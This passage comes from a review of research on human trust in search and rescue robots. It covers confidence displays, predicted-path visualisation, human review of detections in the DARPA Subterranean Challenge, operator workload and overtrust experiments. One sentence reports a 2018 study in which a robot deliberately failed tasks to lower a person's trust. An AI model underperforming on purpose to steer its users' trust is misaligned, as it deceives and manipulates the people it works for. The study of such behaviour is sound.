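People who saw confidence statements trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). They also felt they understood how the robot reached its decisions, although a percentage doesn't show this. They could have learned that the camera was at fault only from the sensor observations. Confidence may be enough for a commander who only needs to know whether to search a room, but an operator deciding whether to switch sensors or bring the robot back also needs the separate readings.

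### When to show it

A robot can report its confidence before it starts a task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this with 155 online participants. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid, where craters ended the attempt and debris knocked the robot off course. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot stated its confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, software calculated the statement from 100 simulated runs. For another, it picked a statement at random, without telling the participants.

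Participants failed significantly fewer tasks with calculated reports than with no report. They also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so some tasks that would have failed may have been abandoned rather than completed. Abandoning a task can still be a good outcome if it saves a robot. Trust ratings rose slightly with calculated reports, but the increase was not significant.

Participants did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence and let it drive more when it reported high confidence. They tended to do this even when the reports were inaccurate, and the display gave them no way to notice the inaccuracy.

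The robot can instead attach a confidence estimate to each recommendation. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) tested this in a simulated search of a damaged building with 66 university volunteers. For each victim, the robot recommended no action, a first-aid kit, a medical team or evacuation, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the robot's confidence in one of two missions.

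The thesis abstract describes trust as higher with confidence information, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with this information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Participants followed 70–72% of the robot's recommendations in every condition. Wolff considers this rate well calibrated because it matches the robot's accuracy.

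Following as many recommendations as the robot gets right is weak evidence of good judgement. If a robot is right about 14 of 20 victims, a person could also follow 14 recommendations by accepting 8 correct ones and all 6 wrong ones. Wolff had also told participants in advance that the robot was 70% accurate, which could by itself explain how many recommendations they followed.

The experiment's main weakness is that the confidence values for individual victims were random. They averaged 70% over the mission but did not indicate which recommendations were wrong, so participants lost nothing by ignoring them. The result therefore does not contradict Wang and colleagues, whose robot tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

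A display can also appear only when a user seems to rely on the robot too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked 116 online participants to look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect the road image themselves or leave it to the drone, which was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The researchers designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

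The software checked participants' choices for over-reliance. It gave a warning if a participant picked the drone when a person would do better, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes.

Participants who received no warning kept relying on the drone in bad weather despite the indicator. The warnings significantly changed participants' choices. One of the four warning groups also scored significantly higher than the group without warnings on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well people tell a signal from noise.

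Two further experiments support parts of this finding. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada gave 70 participants a similar drone task and found that a simple cue helped both people who relied on the drone too little and those who relied on it too much. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) let people either type distorted characters themselves or have an AI read them. Their software predicted whether a person would rely on the AI with and without seeing its confidence, and left the confidence out when it would make little difference.

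In a test with 52 participants, the software could omit many of these cues without noticeably worsening people's decisions. In a comparison group, where cues were omitted at random, decisions got worse as the number of cues fell. The selective method sometimes failed too. One participant relied on three wrong AI answers in a row while the software, set to show few cues, displayed none.

Both methods need information that may be missing in a burning building. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, so their software always had information about when it dropped. A search robot's software would need a runtime monitor to detect a drop. Fukuchi and Yamada trained their prediction software on the choices of 151 people, and a fire brigade is unlikely to have a similar record of its commanders' choices.

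A simpler version could still work. The screen would always display the smoke level and the robot's tested reliability at that level. If the commander marked a room as clear based on a weak report, the screen would prompt them to confirm. This warning would appear at the moment of decision, when the commander could easily overlook a constant indicator.

### Words and numbers

Wang and colleagues cite an older review, which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, because numbers are more precise, but use words when they pass them on. In a search, an operator might read "1.4%" on the screen and tell the commander by radio that the room is "probably empty". The commander could not then compare the risk with a 2% threshold. Designers could prevent this by agreeing on fixed radio phrases that correspond to actions, such as "cleared" and "not cleared".

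In a study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages, such as 67%, than with frequencies, such as 2 out of 3. Yet they said they preferred words, so preferences can be a poor guide to performance. In another study, people gave numbers less weight when they also had anecdotal evidence. Users might similarly give more weight to a clear picture of an apparently empty room than to the reliability figure printed beside it. None of this older research concerned robots, so designers should test the formats again with their own users.

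The most accurate probability may not be the most useful one to display. In a pilot for their experiment, Fukuchi and Yamada found that people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its raw confidence than when they saw a fitted probability of success. They suspect the fitted values were too close to 0% or 100%, while the raw values were more spread out. Displaying raw confidence for this reason would be risky in a search, where the threshold may be 2% and the displayed percentage has to match the actual probability.

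Wolff also compared text with graphics. When the robot gave its confidence, average trust was 5.5 with graphics and 4.8 with text. When it did not, trust was higher with text (5.6) than with graphics (4.8). Wolff had not planned this analysis, and trust ratings cannot show which format led to better decisions.

### Marks on a map

Uncertainty about where a robot will go can appear on its camera image or map. In *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026), 24 people with no experience of remote control drove a simulated robot over rough, moon-like ground. They saw the effect of each command after 2.56 seconds, the shortest time a signal can take to travel to the Moon and back.

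Each participant used four displays. One showed only the delayed video, and another added timelines of the commands on their way to the robot. A third drew the path the robot should follow if nothing disturbed it. The fourth surrounded this path with a cone-shaped envelope marking how far slipping wheels and uneven ground could push the robot off course in the worst case.

| | Video only | Command timing | Predicted path | Path with envelope |
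|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 199 seconds | 204 seconds | 138 seconds | 185 seconds |
| Runs unfinished after 300 seconds | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Median number of pauses to wait for the video | 5 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 20 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |

Users were significantly faster with the predicted path than with any other display, and it was the least demanding to use. The envelope lowered mental demand compared with video alone, but it did not reliably reduce the time or the number of pauses. The command timelines had no measurable benefit.

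Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that drivers need to see where the robot will end up. The timelines were accurate, but drivers had to convert seconds into distances in their heads. The envelope helped drivers spot rocks the robot might hit, but it was often too wide to steer by, and one participant eventually looked mainly at its middle. Engineers have drawn predicted paths for robots controlled with a delay since at least 1990, and this experiment confirms that the idea works. It also suggests that showing the uncertainty in a good prediction can make the prediction harder to use.

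The test may have put the envelope at a disadvantage. Cliffs and boundaries kept the robot on its route, and the main measure was speed, so drivers gained little from knowing how far the robot might stray. The envelope also covered the worst case, and a narrower one that contained, say, 90% of the robot's deviations might be easier to steer by. The ground never changed during the runs, and the delay was constant, so the simple prediction was probably more accurate than it would be among loose rubble.

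As a compromise, Cardinaels and colleagues suggest shortening the predicted path when confidence falls, or making its less reliable parts less prominent. Shortening is probably better, because it limits how far ahead the driver can plan. A change in opacity is easier to overlook, and none of the 15 students who saw one in Boyce and colleagues' experiment named it as useful.

### Sound, and how much detail to give

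Sound can reach operators who are looking elsewhere, but spoken details take time to hear. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared sound with images in a study of 25 people who moved a robot arm with a joystick. Software guessed which object they wanted and helped the arm towards it. Participants received no feedback, or one of four kinds:

- a box around the object that the software thought they wanted
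- boxes around all the possible objects, each with a confidence value
- a spoken name whenever the software changed its guess
- spoken names and confidence values for every object above 40%

All four kinds of feedback improved the match between the software's guess and the participant's goal, and the software changed its guess less often. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants rated visual feedback higher than speech for both understanding and trust. They rarely preferred the detailed speech, and one called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

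How much visual detail participants preferred depended on the task. When they put groceries on shelves, 52% preferred to see every confidence value and 24% preferred the single box. When they sorted recycling on a cluttered table, 16% preferred every value and 48% preferred the single box. Only the single box significantly raised trust, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and it did so only in the cluttered task.

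In these results, as in the earlier ground-vehicle experiment, the fullest display was not consistently the best. They are stronger evidence because participants controlled the robot instead of just watching it. But the software was estimating what the participants wanted, so they could recognise a wrong guess immediately. When a search robot wrongly reports "no person", its operator usually cannot see that the room is occupied.

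In a rescue, sound seems best suited to short alerts about changes that need attention. SPIRIT, the system for a crane-mounted arm, uses audible cues this way when control shifts between the software and the operator. Spoken confidence values for each room would compete with the radio.

### When trust and decisions disagree

A display's effect on users' trust can differ from its effect on their decisions. The students who saw a vehicle's status and reasons gained trust but answered the shared questions no better than the others. People who received calculated reports before a driving task had fewer failures, but their trust barely changed. Designers who choose displays by trust ratings alone might therefore pick one that doesn't improve decisions over one that prevents failures.

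The quality of the confidence estimate explains some of the conflicting results. Earlier research had found that people's trust in image-labelling software depended on its accuracy and did not rise when the software displayed its confidence. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) revisited this finding in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. They suspected that the displayed confidence values had poorly predicted whether a label was correct.

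In two rounds of experiments with eight people each, participants worked with two versions of the software, both right 80% of the time. One took its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen label. The other used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Both versions requested help when their confidence was low and displayed the confidence value afterwards.

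In the first round, trust was about 34% higher with the trained confidence estimate. Warmsley and colleagues report overall gains of about 40% in trust and 5% in team performance. Better estimates can apparently make equally accurate software more useful, because people know when to step in. But the groups were very small, trust rose much more than performance, and the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the displayed value and how much from better-timed requests for help.

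A bad reliability estimate can leave users worse off than having no robot. If the screen in the invented building still showed the clear-air error rate of 0.6% after smoke arrived, it would mislead a commander who follows the sensible rule of skipping "no person" rooms when the error rate is below 2%. The commander would leave those rooms unsearched, although searching every room would do less harm in the smoke.

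In untested conditions, the screen should replace the last valid percentage with "not assessed" so that the commander treats the room as unsearched.

### A worked screen for a "no person" report

Suppose the robot scans room 12 through smoke, with visibility of 4 metres. Its detection rate at that visibility in the invented tests was 78%, with a range of 65% to 87%. Suppose too that it reports "person" for 20% of empty rooms, and that 10 of the building's 200 rooms are occupied. On average it would report "no person" for 2.2 occupied rooms and 152 empty ones, so 1.4% of these reports would be wrong. That figure would be 2.3% if the detection rate were 65%, and 0.8% if it were 87%.

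The screen could read:

For example, a display could show that no person was detected in room 12 but that the room is not cleared. Below that, it could show that about 1.4% of these reports are wrong in this smoke (range 0.8–2.3%) and that the limit for leaving a room unsearched is 2%. It could outline the area of the thermal image hidden by hot smoke and give the time of the scan, 14:31, with a note that this was 20 seconds ago. It could also list the next check, which is another scan from the east door (about 40 seconds).

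The result comes first because people are most likely to look at a plain status. It separates what the robot detected from what the commander may conclude. On the floor plan, room 12 should also have a different colour from both cleared and unsearched rooms.

The screen shows the error rate next to the limit so that the commander does not have to remember what the limit is. It also shows the range because the range extends past the limit, although the best estimate does not. If the range were 0.3% to 0.9%, the commander would make the same decision at either end, and the screen could leave the range out.

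The screen gives the chance that the report is wrong, not the sensor's miss rate. For room 12, the miss rate would be 22%, and a hurried reader could mistake that for a 22% chance that somebody is in the room. Wang and colleagues' software can generate statements about how often a sensor fails to detect something, but they did not test these statements on participants.

The 1.4% also depends on the estimate that 10 rooms are occupied. If 20 were occupied, the figure would be 3.0%. The operator should be able to open the calculation and change the estimate when, for example, a caretaker reports that more people were working late. The detailed view should also state that the displayed range covers only the uncertainty from the detection test.

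The thermal image includes an outline because a picture of an empty floor may be more persuasive than any percentage. The outline puts the reason for doubt where the operator is already looking. Someone reviewing the robot's findings in detail would need a larger image and the original data.

The scan also goes out of date sooner in smoke. With the same 0.1% chance per minute that somebody enters an empty room, the best estimate reaches the 2% limit after about six minutes, compared with 14 minutes in clear air. The software should update this estimate as time passes and mark the scan as out of date by 14:37, even if nobody has opened the report.

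The suggested check must be able to change the decision. If a second scan had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, another "no person" report would reduce the chance that the room is occupied to about 0.4%. Even with a detection rate of only 65%, the chance would be about 1.0%, which is below the limit. But if the robot scans from the same doorway, the hot smoke may hide a person from both scans, and the second report would add almost no information. The screen therefore suggests another door and shows how long the check would take.

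Over the radio, the operator could use a fixed phrase, such as "Room 12, nobody detected, not cleared, scanning again." If the commander tries to mark the room as clear before the second scan, the screen can prompt for confirmation and show again why the room is not cleared.

Before a brigade relies on this screen, its designers should compare it with a version that displays only the first line. Commanders could use both in simulated searches where the testers know which rooms are occupied. Some searches should display wrong error rates, such as rates for clear air when the smoke is thick, to test whether the image and other details help commanders notice the mistake.

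## Having people review the robot's findings

A carefully designed screen for room 12 helps only if the operator has time to read it. When several robots search at once, reports can arrive faster than one person can check them. The best-documented field case is the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended in September 2021. Teams sent robots underground to find objects such as backpacks, ropes and warm mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one member of each team, called the human supervisor, could control the robots once they had entered the course.

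### Rules that made errors costly

In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 hidden objects. A report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, by Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), explains that each team could send only 45 reports, so a team could make at most five wrong reports and still score all 40 points. Earlier rounds allowed 40 reports for 20 objects, but a team lost a point if it reported the same object twice, according to Rouček, Pecka and colleagues (2021) in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments*.

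The international team CERBERUS and the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the highest score, each finding 23 of the 40. CERBERUS used all 45 reports, so 22 of them scored no points. It won the $2 million prize on a tie-break because it scored its last point earlier, with more than a minute left, compared with under 30 seconds for CSIRO.

The supervisor learned immediately from DARPA's server whether a report had scored, and could therefore move a misplaced object on the map and use another report to try again. A rescue commander doesn't learn whether a report is correct until a crew has entered the room.

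### Checking a report, step by step

The CERBERUS supervisor checked each report as follows:

1. The computer plays a sound and adds the new report to a list.
2. The supervisor looks at the camera image. Software has drawn a bounding box, a rectangle around the suspected object, and labelled it with a class, such as "drill".
3. The supervisor accepts the report, rejects it or corrects the class.
4. An accepted report appears as a pin on the map. An orange pin shows the robot's own estimate of the position, and a blue one shows a position that the base station has recalculated.
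5. The supervisor clicks the pin to send the report to DARPA or delete it. The pin turns green if the report scores and red if it doesn't.

Because accepting and sending are separate steps, the supervisor can confirm that an object is real, then wait for a better position before sending the report. Two of the team's 23 points came from reports whose class the supervisor had corrected.

The University of Colorado's Team MARBLE used a similar screen. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version that already merged reports from different robots and let the supervisor correct an object's class or position. The version for the final flashed new reports in large white text, showed repeats in grey, and locked any report that had already scored.

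### Why the detectors gave so many false alarms

A detector reports objects whose confidence score passes a threshold, so a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more objects. A reviewer can reject a false alarm but can't review a detection the robot didn't send. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that CSIRO's team had to accept many false alarms because its detector made more errors in unfamiliar places, and a stricter threshold would have missed too many objects.

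Even a low error rate produces many false alarms, because almost every image shows nothing of interest. Each CERBERUS walking robot checked images from four cameras three times per second, or 43,200 images per hour. If one image in 1,000 caused a false alarm, four robots would produce about 173 false alarms per hour, more than four for every hidden object.

The teams therefore made the robots combine detections before reporting them. A CERBERUS robot used its 3D map to locate the object in the bounding box, and treated later detections near that point as the same object. With each detection, it updated the object's average position and the probability of each class. When a probability passed a threshold, the robot sent one report and ignored further sightings of that object. CSIRO's tracking software likewise let the team keep a low detection threshold and still send the operator far fewer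 reports.

Combining detections removes isolated errors, but it can also make the robot miss real objects. Suppose a robot takes six images of a backpack while driving past, has a 60% chance of recognising it in each, and must recognise it five times before reporting it. If the images are independent, the chance of a report is only 23%, compared with 99.6% if one recognition were enough. Driving at half the speed would give the robot 12 images and raise the chance to 94%, still requiring five recognitions.

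Combining detections doesn't help when the same mistake recurs in every image. The detector that Rouček and colleagues used mistook a red sign reflected in water for a backpack and a piece of paper for a phone, and it could make either mistake again in the next image. The CERBERUS robots also had no access to each other's reports, so two robots that passed the same object could both report it.

### What MARBLE's supervisor caught and missed

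MARBLE came third with 18 points, and *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) accounts for each of them. The robots' visual detectors sent 21 reports, 11 true and 10 false, and the supervisor rejected all the false ones. Five of the true reports were repeats, so the supervisor reviewed 21 reports to find six objects. The paper gives the limit as 40 reports, but CERBERUS sent 45.

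The detectors' misses were a bigger problem. The detectors found only 6 of the 16 visible objects that the robots came near. The supervisor found five more by watching video from the robots, and the other five were never reported. Reviewing the detectors' reports could not have revealed any of these ten.

During the final event, the team noticed spare capacity on its radio network and used it to send video from two of the robots, at one compressed image per second. In the last five minutes, the supervisor went through the saved images and found a helmet. But the supervisor also missed three objects despite having received information about them, which Biggie and colleagues attribute to workload.

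The supervisor did much better with objects that a camera could show than with those that only other sensors could detect.

| Type of object | Reports sent to DARPA | Scored | More than 5 metres off | No such object nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Phones, gas and cubes that emit a Bluetooth signal | 21 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

For phones, gas and cubes, the software reported only where the robot was when the signal passed a threshold. The supervisor had no picture of the source to check and had to guess its position from the map. Instant scoring made repeated attempts worthwhile, so the 11 misplaced reports probably include several for the same object. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that review works best when the reviewer can see the evidence.

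In the invented room search, the most important errors are the missed people. A list of detections omits every room marked "no person", and in smoke 4 of those 156 rooms are occupied. Checking the images from all 156 would take 39 minutes at 15 seconds per room. The software could instead select the rooms where smoke hides most of the thermal image, although another scan may be more useful there than a review.

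### CSIRO's 12 controlled missions

Robinson and colleagues later tested how much it helps to let an operator control the robots. They ran 12 missions of 30 minutes at a test site in Brisbane. Each mission had 16 hidden objects, and most used three robots. In half the missions, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by hand, while in the rest the robots explored on their own.

| | With operator control | Without operator control |
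|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to sending the report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

An operator reviewed the detections in both conditions, so the study measures the value of controlling the robots, not the value of reviewing their detections. To measure the value of review, researchers would have to score the same detections with and without a person's corrections.

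Much of the difference in the number of objects found comes from one pair of missions. On a course where an extra obstacle had created a narrow gap, the team found 14 objects with operator control and 7 without. In three of the other five pairs, the team found the same number within the time limit either way. The lists for the individual missions add up to 79 objects without operator control, not the published 81, which apparently includes two that the operator reviewed after time had run out.

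Controlling the robots distracted operators from the robots' reports. Operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they had control. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the image until more than ten minutes later. In the matching mission without control, the delay for the same mannequin was less than three minutes.

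The design makes the review times hard to compare. The operator-controlled mission always came first, and the mission without control followed on the same course, with the objects in the same places. By then the operator had already seen most of them, which could have made review faster. Operators also were not allowed to correct a class or position in the missions without control, so they had less to do for each report. Robinson and colleagues had not asked the operators to review quickly.

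Only two operators took part, and each had about 100 earlier runs with the system. Less experienced people might gain more from letting the robots work alone, or might fail to notice when a robot needs help.

### Learning to trust the robots

Both operators said that watching the robots work alone had made them more confident in the robots. One concluded that an operator should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. This operator had expected the robots' chosen route to leave too little time to cover the course, but was wrong. On an earlier cave run, operators who distrusted the robots had taken control and caused them to roll over, which damaged the hardware. The operator who advised leaving the robots alone also suggested that newcomers start by watching them explore without help.

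The other operator found the robots "more capable than I gave them credit for" but less efficient than a person who could intervene. After the mission with the narrow gap, this operator said that such places seemed to need human input. This lesson is more useful than a general rise in trust because the operator can use it to decide where to pay attention.

The interviews were mostly about how the robots moved. An operator can learn to trust a robot's choice of route without learning much about whether it recognises people in smoke. A safety observer also followed each robot and could stop it, and many rescuers would not have that help. One operator said that this took away some of the worry. The interviews also do not show whether the operators' new trust was justified.

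### How many reports one person can review

An operator can keep up only if

reports per minute × seconds per review < free seconds per minute

An operator can review reports only in the free seconds left after steering robots, talking on the radio and doing other tasks. If those tasks take 25 seconds of every minute, 35 seconds are left. At 15 seconds per review, the operator can review at most 35 / 15, or about 2.3, reports per minute.

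Even below that limit, reports have to wait because they arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and each review takes equally long, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

wait = S × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of free time that reviews take up, and S is the time a review takes including interruptions. With 35 free seconds per minute, a review that needs 15 seconds of work takes about 26 seconds to finish.

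| Reports per minute | Review work per minute | Share of free time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 43% | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 86% | 77 seconds |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 129% | Keeps growing |

When reports arrive at two per minute instead of one, the wait for review is almost eight times as long. At three per minute, 90 reports arrive in half an hour and the operator reviews 70. The next report then waits almost nine minutes behind 20 others, but the "no person" result for room 12 stayed valid for only six minutes.

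An overloaded operator has to let the queue grow, spend less time on each report or neglect other work. In the final, the CERBERUS team's queue grew and its supervisor neglected other work. The team had set its carbon dioxide alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA had specified, to detect gas from further away. One robot near a gas source kept updating its estimate of the source's position and sent a new report each time. Between minutes 10 and 15, the base station received 30 of these reports, which the supervisor had to review in order of arrival. At 15 seconds each, reviewing them would take seven and a half minutes of undivided attention, or about 13 minutes for an operator with 35 free seconds per minute.

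The supervisor scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. Tranzatto and colleagues link this gap to the large number of gas reports and the work of controlling the other robots. They also name overload as one reason the supervisor placed only three of the robots' eight radio relays. More relays could have brought reports back sooner. In the last seven minutes, the supervisor only chose which reports to send and gave the robots no new places to explore.

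The simplest way to reduce the number of reports is to update an existing one instead of adding another. The list should also put a possible survivor ahead of a gas reading, even if the gas reading arrived first. Prioritising doesn't reduce the total work, so a team still over the limit needs fewer robots or a second reviewer. MARBLE deployed only four robots so that its supervisor could keep track of them. Robinson and colleagues suggest that operators could either control fewer robots or give up control tasks and concentrate on answering reports quickly.

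### Detection and review since 2021

CERBERUS and MARBLE both used versions of YOLO, a neural network that finds only the classes of object in its training data. CERBERUS labelled about 40,000 images by hand to train it. Newer models that combine images and language can look for an object from a written description, such as "a person under a reflective blanket", and describe what an image shows. They could also do some of the work the supervisors did in 2021, such as grouping repeats, rejecting obvious false alarms and moving urgent reports to the top of the list.

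Whether this helps in a fire depends on how well the models work in smoke. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, some robot models performed far worse than others on noisy images. A second model that checks the same smoky image may repeat the detector's mistake.

Better detection doesn't always reduce the operator's workload. If a new detector halves the number of reports per robot and the team doubles the number of robots, the operator has just as many reports to review and more robots to supervise. Cues like those in Ramesh's robot triage work may make the robots easier to supervise, but they don't reduce the number of reports to review.

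Software that rejects reports on its own could also discard a report of a real survivor without anyone noticing. A team can first run it alongside a human reviewer, without letting it delete anything, and count the real detections it would have rejected. To support a claim that it wrongly rejects no more than 1% of real detections in smoke, the team would need 299 independent cases in smoke without an error, the same number as for the robot's own misses.

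## Measuring whether users' trust matches the robot's reliability

CSIRO's two operators came to trust their robots more, but nobody measured whether the robots' reliability justified that trust. To measure this, testers must study the people and the robot in the same trial, know whether each of the robot's reports was correct, and compare what people believed and did with how often the robot was right.

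### What trust questionnaires measure

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. Users rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some are favourable, such as that the system is reliable, and others are unfavourable, such as that it is deceptive. Lewis, Sycara and Walker write in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the statements came from clusters of words that people associated with trust. They count the questionnaire among only three measures of trust in automation that researchers have developed and validated systematically. Many researchers still write a few questions of their own for a study, which makes results hard to compare.

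Yagoda and Gillan wrote their *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* specifically for robots. Users rate 37 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Thirteen are about people and teamwork, such as whether the supervisor is dependable. Others cover the task, the surroundings and the user's own experience. Only the last eight are about the robot and its controls, including its sensor data, navigation and signal. The separate answers could help a designer see what users doubt, but those doubts may not show in the average. If each statement were rated from 1 to 7 and only an operator's rating of the sensor data fell from 7 to 1, the average would drop by just 0.16.

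A robot that is often wrong should score low on either questionnaire, so a higher score is not in itself a better result. A project report on Grantome, covering American research on remotely operated robots, lists the finding that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. A designer could therefore raise scores by hiding the camera images.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found a related problem when people cleared a table with a robot, 201 in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot's software chose its actions based on an estimate of the person's trust. To maximize the team's performance, it sometimes made the robot fail on purpose so the person would trust it less.

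Questionnaire scores also don't convert naturally into reliability, so testers can't tell whether 5.2 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time. They can avoid this problem by asking users how many of the robot's next 20 reports they expect to be right. If an operator expects 18 correct reports in smoke and the robot gets 13 right, the operator's trust is 25 percentage points too high. Asking separately about clear air and smoke, and about detections and positions, would also cover the resolution and specificity of trust that Lee and See describe.

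### Scoring what people do with right and wrong reports

Suppose a robot makes 200 yes-or-no reports, 160 right and 40 wrong, and users accept or reject each one. Testers can calculate:

- the share of right reports accepted, which is low when users under-rely on the robot
- the share of wrong reports accepted, which is high when they over-rely on it
- the share of correct final decisions, meaning right reports accepted plus wrong reports rejected, divided by all reports

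| | Old display | New display | Accepting 80% at random | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 150 of 160 (94%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 128 of 160 (80%) | 160 of 160 (100%) |
| Wrong reports accepted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 172 of 200 (86%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

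With the old display, users make as many correct decisions as they would by accepting every report, so their judgement doesn't increase the total. Accepting 80% of reports at random matches the robot's accuracy on average but gives the worst result in the table, because the rejected reports are no more likely to be wrong than the others. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong reports is a better sign of judgement. It is 60 percentage points with the new display, 19 with the old one and zero for someone who accepts at random.

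With the new display, users accept 18 fewer wrong reports but also reject 6 more right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the type of report. If all 24 are "person" reports, users leave 6 occupied rooms unsearched and avoid 18 needless entries. If a needless entry counts as 1 penalty point and a miss as 50, the new display adds 300 points and removes 18, even though users make 12 more correct decisions. Testers should therefore score "person" and "no person" reports separately.

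Chance could also explain part of the improvement. If all the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point gain runs from about −1 to 13 points. The fall in wrong reports accepted, from 75% to 30%, is too large to put down to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point gain, testers would need about 610 independent decisions per display. They would actually need more, because decisions by one person tend to resemble each other. If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the formula for repeated runs in one tunnel gives about 1,770 decisions, or nearly 90 people, per display. Testers would need fewer people if each person used both displays.

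### When advice makes people worse

People who accept a robot's advice can make worse decisions than they would alone. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

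| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether an answer was right. Operators in hazardous places often don't find out either. People who changed their answers had been less sure of them at the start. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. The robot was no more accurate than a coin toss, so being unsure was not a good reason to defer to it.

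A robot that guesses would never pass the tests for a real mission, so the experiment cannot predict how much worse operators would do if they deferred to a better one. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task was not particularly stressful, and call for studies with military, police or emergency medical staff. The design is still a useful model because the researchers recorded each person's answer before the robot gave its advice, so they could see that people did better alone.

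### The simulated fire evacuation

In the best-known experiment on following a robot in an emergency, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed the robot. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which for some participants first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The marked exit they had come in by was in another direction.

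All 13 participants who had seen the robot perform badly followed it, but with a sample this small, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 79%.

It is also debatable whether the 26 participants over-relied on the robot, because it was pointing to an exit. They ignored a reason to doubt it, but following it might have got them out.

Smaller follow-up tests provide clearer evidence of over-reliance. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it pointed participants to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, across all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). If the 37 include everyone in the main experiment, 11 of the other 16 followed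 it.

### Objections to staged danger

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several objections that the researchers raised themselves. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes another study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research. In all these cases, the share of people who follow the robot overstates their trust.

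The same research group got a very different result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked people to escape from a virtual maze twice, each time with or without a robot guide. The robot either performed well, reaching the exit within 30 seconds, or performed poorly, taking 90 seconds or stopping in a corner with no exit. After a poor performance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53%.

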